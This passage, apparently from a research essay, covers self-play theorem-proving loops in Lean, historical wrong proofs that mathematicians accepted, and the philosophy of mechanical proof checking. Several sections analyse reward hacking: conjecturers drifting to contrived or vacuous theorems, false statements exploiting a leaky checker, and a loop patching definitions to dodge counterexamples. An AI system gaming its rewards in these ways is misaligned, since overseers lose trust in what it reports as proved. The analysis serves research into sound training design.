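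Showing the conjecturer the unsolved target problems mattered more than the Guide did. In the last run in the table, the conjecturer had neither the Guide nor the targets. It still produced many statements that were difficult for the prover, but they did not help solve the targets. When the conjecturer saw the targets but had no Guide, the system clearly beat ordinary training. The external problems, most of which originally came from people, kept the loop useful even after its conjectures had degenerated, but a loop meant to find new mathematics may have no such list.

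Freezing the conjecturer prevents it from learning any shortcut. In the frozen run, however, suitably hard conjectures became scarcer as the prover mastered the kinds of statement the conjecturer tended to write.

AlphaProof can tolerate this limit because it uses conjectures only to help solve one hard problem at a time. A fixed model writes variants of the problem, such as simplifications and generalizations, and the prover trains on them before returning to the original. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, Hubert and colleagues report a solve rate of 43.7% after 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 58.3% after 500 chip-days of training on variants. The second figure used a thousand times as much computing, so the comparison doesn't show how much the variants themselves helped. But the design is safe, because the target problem comes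 from outside the system and a bad variant only wastes computing time.

Hubert and colleagues also used false statements to train AlphaProof. Its main training used about 80 million machine-translated problems, and the system randomly assigned the prover to prove or disprove each statement. If a mistranslation made a problem false, the prover could still learn from a valid disproof.

Collapse can also start with the prover. When Bailey and colleagues trained the prover with a different learning algorithm, its attempts at a given problem became nearly identical, so it tended to solve a conjecture every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward for either outcome, and it stopped improving.

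### When self-play should keep growing

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, work out conditions under which a loop of this kind never runs dry. They treat theorems as points in an infinite network and link two theorems only if every prover of the type in question has a similar chance of proving each. Their result needs five assumptions:

- The loop starts with some theorems whose proofs it knows.
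- Training on a sample of theorems with proofs gives the prover at least some fixed chance p of proving each of nearly all theorems of that kind. The share it misses is at most ε.
- The prover's solve rates on two linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
- The conjecturer can list the neighbours of any theorem.
- Every finite group of theorems has plenty of links leading out of it. If you count the links at each member and add up the counts, at least a fraction 1/κ of the total leads outside the group.

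The prover can then move outwards one step at a time. If it proves a theorem with probability p, it proves each neighbour with probability at least p/2, which is often enough to find a proof by repeated sampling. It trains on those proofs, and its solve rate recovers. Chen and Li show that after t rounds the number of theorems it can prove is at least proportional to

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ,

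provided that ε is below 1/(2κ²). If half the links lead outwards (κ = 2) and training misses 5% of theorems, this lower bound grows by about 18% per round.

Real loops depart from these assumptions. Every point in the network is a theorem, so the conjecturer never proposes a false statement, whereas real ones often do. Requiring solve rates to change smoothly is also a strong condition, since deleting one hypothesis can turn an exercise into an open problem. Chen and Li's conjecturer keeps statements that the prover can already prove fairly often, while STP favors those its prover rarely proves.

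Exponential growth doesn't guarantee interesting mathematics either, since a prover could achieve it by mastering ever longer sums. Chen and Li suggest measuring variety by the number of theorems that lie within a few links of something the prover can prove. A thousand variations on one sum have nearly the same neighbours, so they add little to this measure. Chen and Li's improved conjecturer favours neighbours that lead to different parts of the network. They prove that it explores faster than a conjecturer that picks neighbours at random, but only for a special class of networks made of dense clusters with few links between them.

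### What Lean's check prevents

In all these Lean systems, a false conjecture earns nothing, because no attempt to prove it passes. With a less reliable checker, a false conjecture could earn more than an easy true one. Suppose Bailey and colleagues' loop replaced Lean with the earlier checker that wrongly passes 1% of bad proofs. Over eight independent attempts, a false conjecture would have about an 8% chance of passing at least once. When it did, it would nearly always pass just once, which gives a solve rate of 1/8 and the highest possible value of 1 − s. Averaged over all outcomes, it would earn about 0.067 before the quality score, while a true conjecture that the prover proves 95% of the time would earn at most 0.05.

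Training would make this worse, since the conjecturer would move towards the false statements whose proofs most often got past the checker. Suppose the conjecturer is rewarded for statements that are rarely proved. If the checker passed one in eight bad proofs of some kind, false conjectures with proofs of that kind would get the same reward as hard theorems with a solve rate of 1/8.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) offers some evidence from programming, where one model writes small programs and another predicts their output. When the experiments removed the check on which examples entered the training data, training collapsed irreversibly, whatever the reward. Rewarding the first model according to correct answers even sped up the collapse when the second model's reward wasn't based on correct answers.

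Lean does not prevent rewards for contrived theorems, as the "or" conclusions show, or for vacuous ones. For example, the conjecture "if n² + n + 41 is even, then n is divisible by 7" is vacuous because n² + n + 41 is always odd. Lean will rightly accept a proof that derives a contradiction from the assumption. If the prover found such a proof in only one of eight attempts, the conjecture would earn 7/8 before the quality score, as much as a deep theorem with the same solve rate. This is an inference from the reward formula, not a reported result.

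The other filters wouldn't reliably stop this statement either. STP's elegance filter penalizes long statements with short proofs, and this statement is short. The Guide's rubric has no check that the assumptions can all be true. The statement would probably get full marks for its simple conclusion and the point for having no unneeded assumptions, because the proof depends on the impossible assumption.

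The target problems may already include vacuous theorems, whose assumptions contradict each other. To remove unprovable problems, Bailey and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to label each one and told it to count a problem with contradictory assumptions as solvable, which is logically correct. But earlier steps had removed problems that other provers solved easily, so any remaining vacuous ones probably have contradictions that are hard to spot. The conjecturer then models new statements on the target problems, including any vacuous ones.

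Training partly corrects this problem on its own. As the prover trains on proofs by contradiction, it should get better at finding contradictory assumptions, and conjectures that rely on obvious ones will become too easy to earn a reward. But this would also favour conjectures whose contradictions are harder to find. Testing separately whether the assumptions are consistent would address the problem more directly.

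### A judge that starts from the same model

The prover, the conjecturer and the Guide all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The Guide had one short round of extra training, on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini, to make it format its answers correctly, and then stayed fixed. Its average score for the conjectures was high throughout. That could mean the conjectures were consistently good, or that the Guide favoured statements like those it would have written itself, as Goel and colleagues found with other model judges.

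The measurements of length and "or" conclusions don't depend on the Guide's own judgments, and they show that the Guide prevented the collapse it was designed to prevent. But Bailey and colleagues had already identified the problem by reading the conjectures from a long trial, and had revised the Guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found, including conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can apply a human diagnosis thousands of times, but not that the model would have identified this flaw unaided or would identify the next one.

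Using the same model for the Guide and the conjecturer does less harm here than it would if the Guide also judged proofs. A blind spot they share can let through a pointless theorem, but Lean still rejects every bad proof. Pointless theorems waste training and, in a loop that stores its results, fill up the library. These experiments can't measure that harm because they compare this Guide only with having no Guide. Running the same system with a judge from an unrelated model would help to measure it.

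Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest problems to need a Guide that learns during training, for instance by tracking which conjectures were soon followed by a solution to their target problem. That signal would come from Lean and the target list, so it could correct some of the original model's bad judgements. If the Guide learned from the conjecturer's rewards instead, its standards could drift with the conjectures it judges.

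## Wrong proofs that mathematicians accepted

The self-play systems above can rely on Lean to reject bad proofs. A system that accepts proofs written in ordinary language relies on readers instead, and expert readers have sometimes missed an error for decades. They have missed errors in proofs of both true and false statements. A search for counterexamples can expose a false statement, but it can't expose a bad proof of a true one, because a true statement has no counterexamples.

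### Kempe and the four-colour theorem

By the four-colour theorem, any map on a flat surface can be coloured with at most four colours so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied under the mathematician Arthur Cayley, published a proof in 1879. *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* (Sipka) sets out his argument in modern terms.

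Every map has a country, X, with at most five neighbours. We set X aside, colour the rest of the map with four colours, and then put X back. If its neighbours use only three colours, X takes the fourth. If they use all four, some of the map needs recolouring to free a colour for X.

Kempe did this by swapping two colours, such as red and green, throughout a connected block of red and green countries. The colouring stays valid because no country bordering the block is red or green. Kempe's proof is correct for the case where X has four neighbours. Suppose they are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around X. If the red and green neighbours are in different red-green blocks, swapping the colours in one block makes the two neighbours match. If they are in the same block, it forms a ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow on one side of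 the ring makes those two match instead.

The mistake comes when X has five neighbours and Kempe makes two swaps at once. This nine-country map, smaller than the one that exposed the error historically, is enough to show it:

| Country | Colour | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| X | none yet | A, B, C, D, E |
| A | red | X, B, E, Y, Z |
| B | blue | X, A, C, Y |
| C | yellow | X, B, D, Y, W |
| D | green | X, C, E, Z, W |
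| E | blue | X, A, D, Z |
| Y | green | A, B, C, Z, W |
| Z | yellow | A, D, E, Y, W |
| W | red | C, D, Y, Z |

A and C are in the same red-yellow block (A, Z, W, C), and A and D are in the same red-green block (A, Y, W, D). Kempe's method here is to swap blue and green in B's block and blue and yellow in E's block. B's block contains only B and Y, so B turns green and Y turns blue. E's block contains only E and Z, so E turns yellow and Z turns blue. X's neighbours are now red, green, yellow, green and yellow, which leaves blue for X. But Y and Z, which share a border, are now both blue.

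Each swap is fine by itself, but making one after the other doesn't help. Once Y is blue, it connects E's blue-yellow block to C, so the second swap turns C blue and X again has neighbours of all four colours. The map has a four-colouring (X and Z blue, A and C red, B, E and W green, D and Y yellow), but Kempe's method doesn't reach it from this starting point.

In 1890, eleven years after Kempe's paper, Percy Heawood published a map on which Kempe's method failed. Sipka points out that most of Kempe's sixteen diagrams illustrated definitions and that none showed the argument applied to a complicated map. The rest of the paper was almost all prose. Kempe tried to repair the proof and failed, but Heawood salvaged enough of it to prove that five colours are always enough. According to slides that cite the website Theorem of the Day, every later approach uses Kempe's chains of two-coloured countries.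 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, and a formal proof in Coq followed.

Heawood found the mistake in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem by testing a step of the proof. Testing the theorem on more maps would never have revealed the mistake, since every map has a four-colouring. The counterexample filters described earlier would therefore have passed the theorem without checking Kempe's argument.

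### Dehn's lemma

Max Dehn's lemma of 1910 is about a loop that lies on the boundary of a three-dimensional space and doesn't cross itself. Dehn claimed that if the loop is the edge of a disc inside the space, even one that passes through itself, then it is also the edge of a disc inside the space that doesn't pass through itself.

Gordon (1999) explains in *Three dimensional topology up to 1960* how Dehn tried to remove the crossings. Where two sheets of the disc crossed along a curve, Dehn cut both along it and rejoined them so that they no longer crossed. This works if no more than two sheets meet at any point. Where three sheets meet, the curves cross, and Dehn had no valid argument that all the cuts could fit together.

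Helmuth Kneser found the gap in Dehn's proof in 1929. He had relied on Dehn's lemma in his own paper, which was already in printer's proofs, so he added a footnote about the gap and wrote to Dehn privately. The paper also contained another cut-and-paste argument. Kneser worked it out for discs without triple points and said the general case was analogous. Gordon notes that this argument is open to the same objection as Dehn's.

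In *Max Dehn and Helmut Kneser in 1929*, Rowe adds that B. L. van der Waerden, reviewing the field soon afterwards, wrote that the gap had long been known. If so, Kneser hadn't learned of it in time. Rowe thinks Dehn probably came to believe the lemma was false. Dehn drew a pattern of crossings that his method seemed unable to handle, but in 1935 Ingebrigt Johansson showed that no real disc could have that pattern.

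Christos Papakyriakopoulos proved the lemma in 1957, 47 years after Dehn's paper. He lifted the disc through a series of larger spaces that partly untangle it, and used them to work out which cuts to make. Shapiro and Whitehead simplified the proof in *A proof and extension of Dehn's lemma* (1958). Dehn's cut-and-paste idea was sound, but his proof was missing the hardest part of the argument.

### A missing part of the classification of finite simple groups

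Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry. Finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes, and the classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups. Aschbacher (2004), in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, recalls that mathematicians generally dated its proof to around 1980. The proof was very long and scattered across the literature, and some of the "well-known" results it used had never appeared in print.

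Over the next twenty years, group theorists found several gaps and closed most of them quickly. The serious one was in the classification of the quasithin groups, which Geoff Mason had announced in about 1980 but never published. He had slowly sent a few colleagues a long manuscript, section by section, and for years nobody realised that it was incomplete.

Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith began a new proof in January 1996, as they report in *Quasithin Groups* (1998). They finished it in 2004, and it left the classification unchanged. The proof fills two volumes, which a *Book Review* from the American Mathematical Society lists at 1,221 pages.

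This case differs from Kempe's and Dehn's because most mathematicians never had a faulty argument to read and relied on an announcement instead. They relied on it heavily, since they usually use the classification by reducing a problem to simple groups and then going through the list. Aschbacher writes that hardly any of the major pre-1980 problems in finite group theory were still open by 2004. A simple group missing from the list could have undermined any solution that checked only the groups on it. An AI loop would run the same risk if its prover could cite a result marked "proved" before the proof was in the library.

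### Grunwald's theorem, proved twice and false

Wilhelm Grunwald, a former student of the number theorist Helmut Hasse, published his theorem in 1933. According to the theorem, a number field (the rational numbers, possibly enlarged with numbers such as √2) always has an extension of a certain simple kind with any prescribed behaviour at finitely many primes. It would follow that any rational number that is an nth power modulo all but finitely many primes is the nth power of a rational number.

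The number 16 is a counterexample for n = 8. The expression x⁸ − 16 factors as

(x² − 2)(x² + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 2x + 2).

The last two factors have the roots 1 ± s and −1 ± s, where s² = −1. So 16 is an eighth power modulo a prime whenever 2, −2 or −1 is a square modulo that prime. For any odd prime, at least one of them is, because if 2 and −1 are both non-squares, their product −2 is a square. Modulo 7, for example, 3² has the same remainder as 2, so 3⁸ has the same remainder as 2⁴ = 16. But 16 isn't the eighth power of a rational number, because its only real eighth roots are √2 and −√2, which are irrational.

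Roquette (2005), in *The Brauer-Hasse-Noether theorem*, traces the error to a lemma in Grunwald's 1932 thesis, where Grunwald overlooked that the prime 2 must be treated differently from odd primes. In 1942, George Whaples published a second proof of the theorem, which was also wrong. It was simpler and avoided some of Grunwald's methods, but still used class field theory.

In 1948, a student presented Whaples's proof in Emil Artin's seminar at Princeton. Some days later Shianghao Wang, who had been in the audience, came to Artin's office with a counterexample to a lemma in the proof. An hour or two later he had a counterexample to the theorem itself. John Tate, also a student there, remembered that everyone was astonished that a famous theorem with two published proofs could be wrong, when they had all just heard one of the proofs "without our noticing anything".

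Hasse had used Grunwald's theorem to prove the Brauer–Hasse–Noether theorem, a major result about certain number systems where the order of multiplication can matter, so the counterexample put that result in doubt too. Hasse soon showed that the result needed only a weaker version of Grunwald's theorem, which holds in every case. The full theorem can fail only when n is divisible by 8, and Hasse and Wang each published a corrected statement in 1950. If a prover cites a false theorem in exactly the case where it fails, switching to a weaker, true version would not repair the proof.

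### Two papers that couldn't both be right

Two topological spaces have the same homotopy type if, roughly, each can be continuously deformed into the other. Alexander Grothendieck suggested describing homotopy types with ∞-groupoids, algebraic objects that record a space's points, the paths between them, the deformations between paths, the deformations between those, and so on. In 1991, Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a proof that strict ∞-groupoids are enough. In these, several rules for combining paths and deformations hold exactly, instead of only up to a further deformation.

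Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, showed in 1998 that this couldn't be right, because no strict version can represent an ordinary sphere. Take two deformations a and b that each start and end at the path that never leaves a single point. They can be combined in two ways, written ∗₀ and ∗₁, and a trivial deformation e changes nothing in either. The strict rules then give

a ∗₁ b = (a ∗₀ e) ∗₁ (e ∗₀ b) = (a ∗₁ e) ∗₀ (e ∗₁ b) = a ∗₀ b.

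Inserting e in the other positions gives a ∗₁ b = b ∗₀ a, so a and b can be swapped exactly. On a sphere, moving one past the other can leave a twist that can't be undone, and the strict rules can't represent that twist.

Simpson didn't identify the wrong step in the 1991 proof. *Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky, 2014), the slides of a talk, gives this as one reason the matter stayed unsettled, since the mistake could just as well have been in Simpson's counterexample. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply, and Voevodsky remained sure that they were right until the autumn of 2013. He also attributes the delay to reputation, because he and Kapranov were well known by 1998, and other mathematicians stopped using the result but never challenged them on it.

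According to *Weak identity arrows in higher categories*, Simpson concluded that there was an error in one paper or the other. Henry (2017) reported in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* that most people accepted that Simpson was right, but that it was still unclear where the mistake was. Voevodsky's *Publications* list at the Institute for Advanced Study now carries a warning that the main theorem is false and that the error is probably in the proof of Lemma 3.4.

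*Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (Hadzihasanovic, 2020) confirmed this with an explicit counterexample. Kapranov and Voevodsky had claimed that if two diagrams with the same boundary represent the same thing in the strict theory, a series of elementary moves turns one into the other. But a can slide past b in two opposite ways. Both amount to doing nothing in the strict theory, yet on a sphere no series of elementary moves turns one into the other. Hadzihasanovic also proved a version of the main result in the first half of the 1991 paper, so part of their approach was sound.

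A contradiction can be easy to detect, as the calculations above assumed, and still take years to resolve. This one was public from 1998, but Voevodsky took 15 years to accept which paper was wrong, and Hadzihasanovic published an exact diagnosis only after 22 years. A loop that finds a contradiction in its library would also have to work out which of the two results to remove, and until it did, everything built on either would be in doubt.

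| Result | Proof published or announced | Problem found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 1879 | 1890, by Heawood | True; proved in 1976 |
| Dehn's lemma | 1910 | 1929, by Kneser | True; proved in 1957 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 1980 | Several gaps over the next two decades | True; last serious gap closed in 2004 |
| Grunwald's theorem | 1933, and again in 1942 | 1948, by Wang | False; corrected in 1950 |
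| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem | 1991 | 1998, by Simpson | False; faulty step confirmed in 2020 |

### Why so many readers missed the errors

Voevodsky had a second such experience with a paper on cohomology that he wrote in 1992–93. Several groups studied the paper in seminars from 1993 onwards and used it in their own work, but none of them noticed that it contained a false lemma. Voevodsky found the mistake himself in 1999–2000, while giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications. Voevodsky concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct.

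Mathematicians probably also missed these errors because they believed the conclusions. The four-colour theorem and Dehn's lemma looked true and were true, so nobody found a counterexample that would have made them recheck the proof. Grunwald's theorem was false only in unusual cases, and a second proof must have made it seem even more certain. An AI checker that rates a statement as likely to be true may also check its proof less carefully.

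Readers with the same training also tend to skip the same steps. Whaples and Grunwald both worked within class field theory, and everyone at Artin's seminar was learning it. Kneser, who understood exactly what was wrong with Dehn's argument, had left the same kind of gap in his own. These oversights resemble the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found. The prime 2 was the kind of edge case on which Nogueira and colleagues' programs tended to fail together.

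We can't separate these three causes in the historical cases, because the same readers often trusted the author, expected the result and had learned the same methods. It's easier to see what the people who found the errors did differently. Heawood built a map on which one step of Kempe's proof fails. Wang started by trying to refute a lemma, which led him to a counterexample to the theorem. Deligne checked every step of Voevodsky's argument. An AI system that proves its own conjectures could copy this by having its checker try to refute each lemma separately, rather than only judge whether the whole proof looks right.

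### Why famous cases don't give an error rate

None of these accounts estimates what share of published proofs are wrong, and the cases themselves don't provide enough information to work it out. They are famous because the theorems mattered and someone eventually found the mistakes. A list of such cases can't include wrong proofs that nobody has noticed, and it leaves out the many correct proofs needed to calculate a rate.

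Known error rates are biased against famous papers, because few people read obscure proofs closely. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of proofs are wrong in both a group of 1,000 famous papers and a group of 100,000 obscure ones, which makes 20 wrong proofs in the first group and 2,000 in the second. If readers find 90% of the errors in the famous papers but only 5% of those in the obscure ones, they will know of 18 and 100. The known error rates are then 1.8% and 0.1%, so famous papers look 18 times as error-prone even though the two groups are equally reliable. More than nine in ten of the errors are still undiscovered.

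A count would also depend on what qualifies as an error. Gordon mentions a gap in James Singer's detailed proof of a basic theorem about three-dimensional spaces, which later work closed. Roquette notes that the original Brauer–Hasse–Noether paper contained a faulty proof of a lemma, which Hasse corrected in 1949. Counting every such flaw would give a much higher rate than counting only false theorems. Some mistakes never reach print. In 1931, Carl Ludwig Siegel sent Hasse a proof on a postcard, and Hasse wrote back to explain why it didn't work.

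To measure the error rate in published proofs properly, someone would have to choose proofs at random, agree in advance on what counts as an error, and check every step. Formalizing papers comes closest to this and has exposed errors that readers missed, but people usually choose papers to formalize for their importance or convenience rather than at random. Even a reliable rate for journals wouldn't apply to an AI loop, because journals mostly receive proofs that their authors believe and have already tried to check, while a loop may submit every attempt it makes.

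## Whether acceptance by mathematicians is what makes a proof reliable

Expert readers missed the errors in those proofs for years, yet mathematicians seldom have to give up a well-known theorem. One possible reason is that they find mistakes later, when they explain the proof to each other, simplify it or use the theorem in other work. If reliability comes from this activity, then a theorem that an AI system proves, checks and reuses on its own lacks that reliability, however carefully a program has checked each line.

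One way to compare the views on this is to imagine that a prover writes a correct formal proof a million lines long, which a proof assistant accepts but no person has read. At a minute per line, reading it would take about eight years of full-time work. Is the theorem true, does anyone know that it is true, and does anyone understand why?

Because the proof is correct, the formal statement follows from the axioms whether or not anyone reads the proof. The two sides disagree about what people know and understand, but they are often addressing different questions, one about knowledge and the other about understanding.

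### The argument from social processes

In program verification, people try to prove that a computer program meets its specification. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that it would fail, and their reason was a claim about mathematics:

1. A proof doesn't settle whether a theorem is true. It is one step towards confidence, since even excellent mathematicians publish wrong proofs.
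2. Other mathematicians correct the mistakes, and formal logic doesn't. They listen to the proof, referee it, put it in their own terms, find other proofs, generalize the theorem and use it elsewhere.
3. Mathematicians do this only for proofs that attract them, which mostly means simple ones.
4. Verifications are long, shallow and dull, so nobody will read one, let alone retell it.
5. Verifications therefore can't earn trust gradually, as theorems do. People must believe them blindly or not at all.

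There is good evidence that a proof alone doesn't settle whether a theorem is true. In 1945, Hans Rademacher thought he had solved the Riemann hypothesis, and *Time* magazine announced it. In another case, an American and a Japanese team of topologists proved contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, but neither could discredit the other's. A third team then produced a proof supporting the American result, and the Japanese team reconsidered its work.

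The account of how trust grows is also convincing for famous theorems. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a law about which numbers are squares modulo a prime, and there are now more than fifty. In 1964, when Paul Cohen used a new technique called forcing in set theory, hardly anyone understood his proof. Others restated the idea algebraically, generalized it and applied it, and by 1979 graduate students routinely learned it.

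Program verifications don't get this treatment. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns to find the message "VERIFIED" and 20,000 lines of proof that nobody will read. The programmer may then remove safeguards that now seem unnecessary, which would make any failure worse. On this view, nobody is justified in believing the million-line theorem either, since the only reason to believe it is faith in a machine.

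The argument also counts against most of mathematics. De Millo and colleagues cite the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and add that only a tiny fraction are ever understood and believed by any sizable group. If theorems become trustworthy only by being read and retold, nearly all of those 200,000 are no more trustworthy than a verification.

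Mathematicians use such theorems anyway. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally check every result that new work needs, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Voevodsky's false lemma went unnoticed in this way. Retelling and reuse may explain why quadratic reciprocity is secure, but they can't explain much about the reliability of an ordinary lemma that three people have read.

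### Whether a check needs interested readers

The journal printed several pages of letters six months later, in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Many of the writers were delighted, but the computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected. He wrote that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that its correctness isn't something to be "decided by a general election". Lamport is right about truth, but his objection doesn't address the original argument, which was about how people find out whether a theorem is true.

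W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, gave the more useful reply. People trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces, and Maurer hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way. Maurer also disputed the claim that formal proofs must be impossibly long. De Millo and colleagues had cited an estimate of two thousand pages for a formal proof of one conjecture by Ramanujan, starting from set theory and elementary analysis. But a formal proof can cite lemmas, as an informal one does, and Maurer estimated that it would be ten to a hundred times as long as the informal proof. Maurer calculated that a computer running a million instructions per second could check all 1,907 pages of *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Whitehead's formal treatment of elementary mathematics, in under two hours. A present-day processor would need a few seconds.

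De Millo, Lipton and Perlis answered that there was no objective evidence that verification found errors any better than ordinary testing, only the testimony of people who did verification for a living. It was fair to ask for such evidence in 1979, and the right place to look for it is the record of proof assistants since then.

But their argument has a gap that doesn't depend on the record. They infer that if nobody will read a proof, nobody has grounds to believe it, but a mechanical check can provide those grounds. Instead of reading the million lines, people have to trust the kernel, which is short enough for them to read, criticize and rewrite from scratch. All the activity that De Millo and colleagues describe can go into that one program, and every proof it accepts then benefits. The proof's dullness doesn't matter either, since the program checks line 900,000 exactly as it checked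 line 1. So if the kernel and the machine running it are reliable, people can know that the formal statement is a theorem without reading its proof.

This reply doesn't answer one objection from 1979, which applies directly to a closed loop. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that proving a program matches its specification is worth something only if someone derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, people adjust the program or the specification until the two agree. A model that writes a definition, a conjecture about it and the proof can reach agreement the same way. The kernel will confirm that the three fit together, but that is no evidence that the definition was the intended one.

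A loop also can't easily reproduce the social process by itself. Mathematicians trust a theorem somewhat more when it has many uses and never leads to a contradiction, but a loop's later theorems come from the same model, and a consistent error never produces a contradiction. Repeated proofs also reassure people, but a second proof by the same model adds little if it uses the same mistaken lemma. Even Grunwald's false theorem had two proofs by two people. The fifty proofs of quadratic reciprocity are much better evidence because they come from people who thought about it in different ways.

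### Fetzer on proofs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer agreed in 1988 that verification must fail but rejected the social explanation. He distinguished formal proofs from proof sketches and took most proofs in journals to be sketches. On his view, mathematicians use the social process to decide which sketches correspond to a formal proof. If so, the million-line proof doesn't need the social process, because it isn't a sketch. Barwise (1989) summarizes the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*.

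Fetzer's own objection, in *Program Verification* (1988), was that people can verify an algorithm by deduction because it is a logical structure, but can't do this for a program, which causes things to happen in a physical computer. He argued that nobody can know with certainty how a physical object will behave. By this argument, "the proof assistant accepted the proof" in the test case describes a physical event, and a faulty chip could have produced the same message for a bad proof.

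The replies were furious. A letter in *Editorial Process Verification* accused Fetzer of misstating the goal of verification, which it said was never to provide an absolute guarantee. Bevier, Smith and Young, in a letter Barwise quotes, argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter. They added that if this gap ruled out useful conclusions, physical science would be impossible.

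Barwise thought the dispute depended on the difference between a mathematical model and the thing it models. In his view, Fetzer was clear about this difference, but the defenders of verification sometimes blurred it. A theorem about a program is a theorem about the model. We need separate evidence that the machine behaves like the model, and for computers this evidence is unusually good because people designed them to behave that way.

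Someone who worries about a faulty chip can run the million-line proof again on different hardware. If a few runs agree, a random fault is a very poor explanation for the result. A bug in the checker would repeat, so rerunning helps only with hardware faults. Fetzer's standard, that uncertainty about the physical world prevents knowledge, rules out too much. A mathematician reads a proof with a physical brain, which is less predictable than a chip, so by that standard nobody would know any theorem with a proof long enough to need careful reading.

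### Proofs that change the theorem

The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave a different reason for valuing criticism by other mathematicians. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), he followed the history of Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

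Cauchy's proof of the formula starts by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This works for a cube, but critics came up with solids that broke the formula:

| Solid | V − E + F |
|---|---|
| Cube | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 |
| Square picture frame with bevelled corners | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 |

A defender of the formula can declare that the picture frame isn't a "real" polyhedron, which Lakatos called monster-barring. Finding the step of the proof that fails is more fruitful. Even with one face removed, the frame can't be stretched flat, because of the hole through its middle. That suggests a condition to add to the theorem, and eventually a better idea of what the theorem is about. As De Millo and colleagues note, Lakatos showed that mathematicians reformulated the result repeatedly for almost two hundred years before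 it settled.

This kind of criticism works on definitions, which a kernel takes as given. Suppose the million-line theorem is about polyhedra and its definition implicitly excludes solids with holes. The proof is still correct, and people can still know that the formal statement holds, but they don't know whether it was the statement worth proving. A closed loop could have this problem even with a perfect checker. If its filter finds the picture frame as a counterexample, the easiest way to rescue the conjecture is to add a clause excluding the frame, and a system rewarded for proved theorems has every incentive to do that.

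In their answer to the letters, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis quoted Lakatos as saying, in effect, that certainty is a symptom of poor imagination. This doesn't work as an argument against mechanical checking, because someone who is certain that each step follows can still doubt the definitions, and has more time to do so.

### The four-colour theorem as an experiment

Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem relies on a computer to check well over a thousand arrangements of countries. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko listed three features that people expect of a proof: it convinces mathematicians, a person can survey it from start to finish, and it can be formalized. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who accept the theorem have changed what they mean by "proof" and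 let a kind of experiment into mathematics.

Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon. Simon first publishes ordinary proofs, but later writes only that a proof is too long to print and that Simon has checked it. Other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a reason to believe a theorem. Tymoczko thought "the computer says" had the same form as "Simon says", but differed in that people had good evidence that computers were reliable.

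Two replies in 1980 questioned how new this was. Paul Teller argued that surveying is a way of checking whether something is a proof, so using a computer changes the method of checking but not the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that ordinary proofs also contain long calculations, and that anyone who trusts the results already relies on the person or pencil-and-paper method that produced them.

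Both replies seem correct, but Tymoczko's question about evidence remains a good one, and the Martian story helps distinguish two kinds of AI system. The only evidence for a language model's report that it has checked a written proof is the model's track record, as with Simon. A prover that outputs a million lines of Lean provides much more evidence, because anyone can run those lines through a different checker without trusting the prover. People can therefore know the theorem roughly as they know the result of a well-repeated experiment. If knowing a theorem requires following the argument, then nobody knows this one, but by that standard hardly anyone knows the four-colour theorem either.

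### Why written proofs are usually right

If formal checking gives knowledge, we still need to explain why written proofs that nobody has formalized usually hold up. The philosopher Jody Azzouni proposed in *The Derivation-Indicator View of Mathematical Practice* (2004) that a written proof indicates a formal derivation, a sequence of steps that a machine could check. In his view, readers tend to agree about whether the proof works because this derivation exists, even though they never see it. This would explain why mathematicians reach agreement much more easily than most other scholars.

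An obvious objection is that people wrote and recognized good proofs for two thousand years before anyone had a formal system. In 2015, Fenner Tanswell objected that a single written proof could be formalized in many ways, in different systems and with different details filled in, and nothing in the proof determines which of these derivations it indicates. *Epistemic Value of Proof* goes further and argues that logicians designed formal systems, and kept adjusting them, to fit existing written proofs. It is therefore no surprise that good written proofs can be formalized, and this can't be what makes them good.

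The point about design is a strong objection to Azzouni's explanation, but it doesn't weaken the case for formal checking. A thermometer calibrated against people's sense of hot and cold can still correct someone with a fever. *Epistemic Value of Proof* accepts that when a proof fails formally, the failure points to a real difference from proofs that work. In the test case, the million lines of formal proof are already a derivation, so they don't need to indicate one.

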